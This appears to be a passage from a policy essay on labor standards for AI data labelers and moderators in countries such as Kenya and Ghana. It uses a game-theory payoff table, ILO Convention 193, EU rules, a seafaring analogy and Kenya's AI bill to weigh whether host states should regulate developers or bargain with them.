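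### Two countries competing for the same jobs

Suppose a vendor splits 2,000 labeling jobs evenly between Kenya and Ghana. Sama's average pay of $301 a month comes to about $3,600 a year. If that is 37 percent more than a worker could earn elsewhere, the job is worth about $1,000 a year more to them than the alternative. Suppose also that minimum standards for pay, exposure to harmful content and severance would make each job worth another $600 a year to the worker. If both countries adopt the standards, the vendor cuts a tenth of the jobs. If only one does, the vendor moves 800 of its 1,000 jobs there to the other country and leaves the 200 that are hardest to move.

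| | Ghana keeps low standards | Ghana adopts the floor |
|---|---|---|
| **Kenya keeps low standards** | Kenya $1 million, Ghana $1 million | Kenya $1.8 million, Ghana $320,000 |
| **Kenya adopts the floor** | Kenya $320,000, Ghana $1.8 million | Kenya $1.44 million, Ghana $1.44 million |

The amounts are yearly gains to workers. Kenya does better with low standards whatever Ghana does, and the same is true for Ghana. In this prisoner's dilemma, both keep low standards and get $1 million each, instead of the $1.44 million each would get with a common floor.

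The result depends heavily on how much work would move. A country that adopts the floor alone breaks even if it keeps 625 of its 1,000 jobs, since 625 × $1,600 is $1 million. Keeping that many might be realistic for an exposure limit on an experienced team, but it is much less likely for routine image labeling. No one has measured how much work would leave, and a minister who remembers how quickly Remotasks left Kenya will probably assume the worst.

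Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose both countries have adopted the floor and each would drop it for good if the other did. Kenya would gain $360,000 in the first year by undercutting Ghana and lose $440,000 in every later year, so it should keep the floor as long as it values a dollar next year at 45 cents or more today. With ten such countries, a single undercutter could draw jobs from nine others, and the threshold rises to 94 cents. No country could hire that many people in a year, but a politician facing an election might still be tempted to undercut the others.

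A small group of governments would therefore have the best chance, especially for work that few countries can do. Kenya and Tanzania have a large share of the world's Swahili speakers. If the two governments agreed on rules for safety testing in Swahili, a developer would have trouble finding enough fluent testers who live elsewhere and know current slang.

The table leaves out AI safety. If Kenyan inspectors made a model slightly safer, everyone the model affects would benefit, and less than 1 percent of the world's people live in Kenya. A government that considered only its own citizens would give safety very little weight and would probably give up access to raters' records long before it gave up a minimum wage.

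Other countries could pay for that benefit. In the example, if Kenya adopts the floor alone, its workers lose $680,000 a year. Norway spends billions of dollars a year on foreign aid and could easily cover the loss. It would have to pay the 800 people who lost their jobs, because a grant to the labor ministry wouldn't help them. Norway would want the right to inspect in return.

### What Convention 193 adds

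The ILO's convention on platform work is the most serious attempt at a common minimum standard. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the vote on June 12, 2026, was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. These are totals of delegates, not countries, because each ILO member sends four delegates who vote separately: two from government, one for employers and one for workers.

Australia, Indonesia, Mexico, Namibia, Oman and Spain were among those voting in favor. The United States and New Zealand voted against, and Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile, Libya and the United Kingdom abstained. The American vote matters most here because many platforms that sell data work to frontier developers are American. During the negotiations, employers' representatives and a few governments asked for more flexible rules.

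Some of the convention's protections, including the right to organize and a safe workplace, apply to everyone who labels data or moderates content through a platform. Others depend on employment status. For example, employees must get at least the minimum wage, but governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. Governments must determine that status mainly by how people actually work and get paid.

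The rules on software are the most useful for data quality. A platform must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them. Under a right designed to protect wages, a rater whose work a program rejects without pay could ask for a written explanation and a review by a person. If many raters asked about the same kind of item, the platform might discover that its guidelines were wrong, and correcting them would modestly improve the model.

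Eurofound (2026), the EU agency for research on working conditions, explains that platforms can't avoid the convention by working through intermediaries or across borders. Member states must cooperate with one another, and each must decide for itself how platforms and intermediaries share responsibility. Kenya could therefore conceivably ratify the convention and still put most of the responsibility on the local vendor.

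The convention has other gaps. A developer that hires a platform is usually not a platform itself, so the convention would apply more easily to Scale AI than to OpenAI. It also lets each country set its own minimum wage, so Ghana could still undercut Kenya on pay. The ILO ran out of time to finish the detailed recommendation meant to accompany it.

No country appears to have ratified Convention 193 yet, which is normal six months after adoption. The ILO's 2019 convention on violence and harassment at work got its first ratification about a year after adoption and took effect a year after that. At the same pace, Convention 193 would take effect in mid-2028.

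### The EU directive and the unions' protocols

EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive presumes that a platform employs the people whose work it directs and controls, and it requires platforms to have people oversee important automated decisions. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it could help a labeler in Lisbon but not one in Nairobi. If the directive makes European labelers more expensive, some of their work may move to Nairobi.

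Unions can ask for the same terms in several countries without waiting for governments. In 2025 an alliance of moderators' unions, organized by UNI Global Union, published protocols for safe content moderation. They call for limits on daily exposure to disturbing material, realistic quotas, living wages, and counseling that continues after the job ends. The protocols aren't binding on companies, but a vendor that moved work from Nairobi to Accra to escape a union's demands might face the same demands there if the workers in both cities were organized, which most currently are not.

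### How the rules for ship crews work

Seafaring has the same basic problem as data work, since employers are usually foreign, workers come from poorer countries, and employers can hire elsewhere. Yet seafarers have worldwide minimum labor standards. The ILO even hosts talks in which shipowners and unions agree on a minimum basic wage for an able seafarer, which is $690 a month in 2026.

The Philippines, the largest supplier of crews, sets the minimum terms of its seafarers' contracts. Foreign shipowners hire through licensed local agencies, and the agency and the shipowner are jointly liable if a seafarer wins a claim. Kenyan moderators would lose this protection if courts read clause 11 as the critics do, because the foreign company would not be liable.

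The Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, then covers what happens after the ship sails. It requires at least ten hours of rest in any 24 and records to prove it. Larger ships must carry a labor certificate from the country whose flag they fly. Inspectors in any ratifying country's port can board a visiting ship, check its records and, for serious breaches, hold it until the owner fixes them. They can do this even if the ship's flag state never ratified the convention, so owners gain little by registering in a lax country. Ghana, India, Kenya and the Philippines have all ratified it.

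A version of port inspection for data work might require any model sold in the EU to carry a labor certificate, even if the raters' home countries had not signed an agreement. Inspectors could ask for records of raters' exposure to disturbing content, as port inspectors ask for records of seafarers' rest.

The comparison fails in several ways, most importantly because a ship has to enter a port. A held ship can cost its owner tens of thousands of dollars a day, so owners have a strong reason to fix problems quickly. Ratings are sent as files that no customs officer sees, and the raters may have moved on to other jobs by the time a model reaches European customers. Regulators could block the model instead, but few governments would cut off their own users over working conditions abroad.

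Filipino seafarers have to pass through an airport to reach their ships, and the government can stop them from leaving without an approved contract. A labeler in Manila doesn't leave the country to work, so the government would have to find the contract through payment records or by asking the worker, who may keep quiet to avoid losing the work.

Officers and crews need internationally recognized training certificates, which makes them harder to replace than routine labelers. Experienced red-teamers and medical raters are also harder to replace, but many of them live in rich countries. The seafarers' floor also took decades of conventions and union campaigns to build. Host states would be trying to copy it while developers are already replacing some data work with AI.

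### Whether to regulate or to bargain

Countries that host no frontier developer but have some influence in AI are often called middle powers, and researchers disagree about how they should use that influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what the 20, including the EU, have adopted. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of the study's four areas, which include risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU none requires a developer to evaluate its model.

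The study describes Kenya and Nigeria as drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. Enacting such duties is harder. In October 2026 a Kenyan Senate committee rejected the country's AI bill because it feared that heavy penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*).

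Schwab and colleagues also summarize the policy writer Anton Leicht's case against trying. He argues that rules from middle powers never had much effect on frontier developers and are now counterproductive, because the US government treats control over its AI companies as a strategic matter. These countries bear much of the disruption from AI and get few of the gains, and Leicht thinks they would do better to govern how people use AI at home.

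Labor standards are less open to the related objection that developers can satisfy foreign rules cheaply, by selling the same model everywhere and giving European customers more paperwork. A rater's choices go into one model that the developer sells in every market, so the developer can't improve raters' conditions for the European version alone. If a standard covered all the data work behind a model, the developer would have to follow it worldwide. The developer could still replace the raters or refuse to sell.

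*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, suggests four strategies: specializing in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with the United States or China, pooling sovereignty with other countries, and hedging by using AI from several sources. Specializing in data work gives a state little leverage if buyers can find the same work in a dozen countries. Pooling seems more promising for host states, for the reasons in the payoff table.

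Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about countries like India, Singapore and South Korea. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so trust has to come from certification, audits and disclosure, much as regulators approve drugs whose mechanism is uncertain. Countries that run credible audits could gain influence. Tran adds that a country's position doesn't automatically give it leverage, and the countries in the study are richer or larger than Kenya. India could plausibly certify data vendors for its whole region, but Ghana would have trouble getting a developer to care about its certification.

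For most host states, bargaining over jobs and investment offers more immediate gains than trying to regulate a developer directly, but a good bargain gets something in return. The Kenyan bill, as published, offers companies more legal certainty and contains no promise from them about how many people they will employ or for how long. Eight months after the Senate passed it, Sama gave notice to 1,108 people because Meta had ended its contract. This suggests that legal protection wasn't the deciding factor for Meta, though it doesn't prove that the offer would fail, since the bill wasn't yet law.

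Kenya could still ask for more before Ruto signs the bill. It could limit liability only for clients that promise two years of orders, as clothing brands did in Bangladesh, and pay into a fund that covers workers' claims when a vendor fails. It could also address safety directly by asking for raters to have the right to report dangerous instructions to an independent body. Companies might refuse, but Kenya has more bargaining power now than it will once the bill becomes law.
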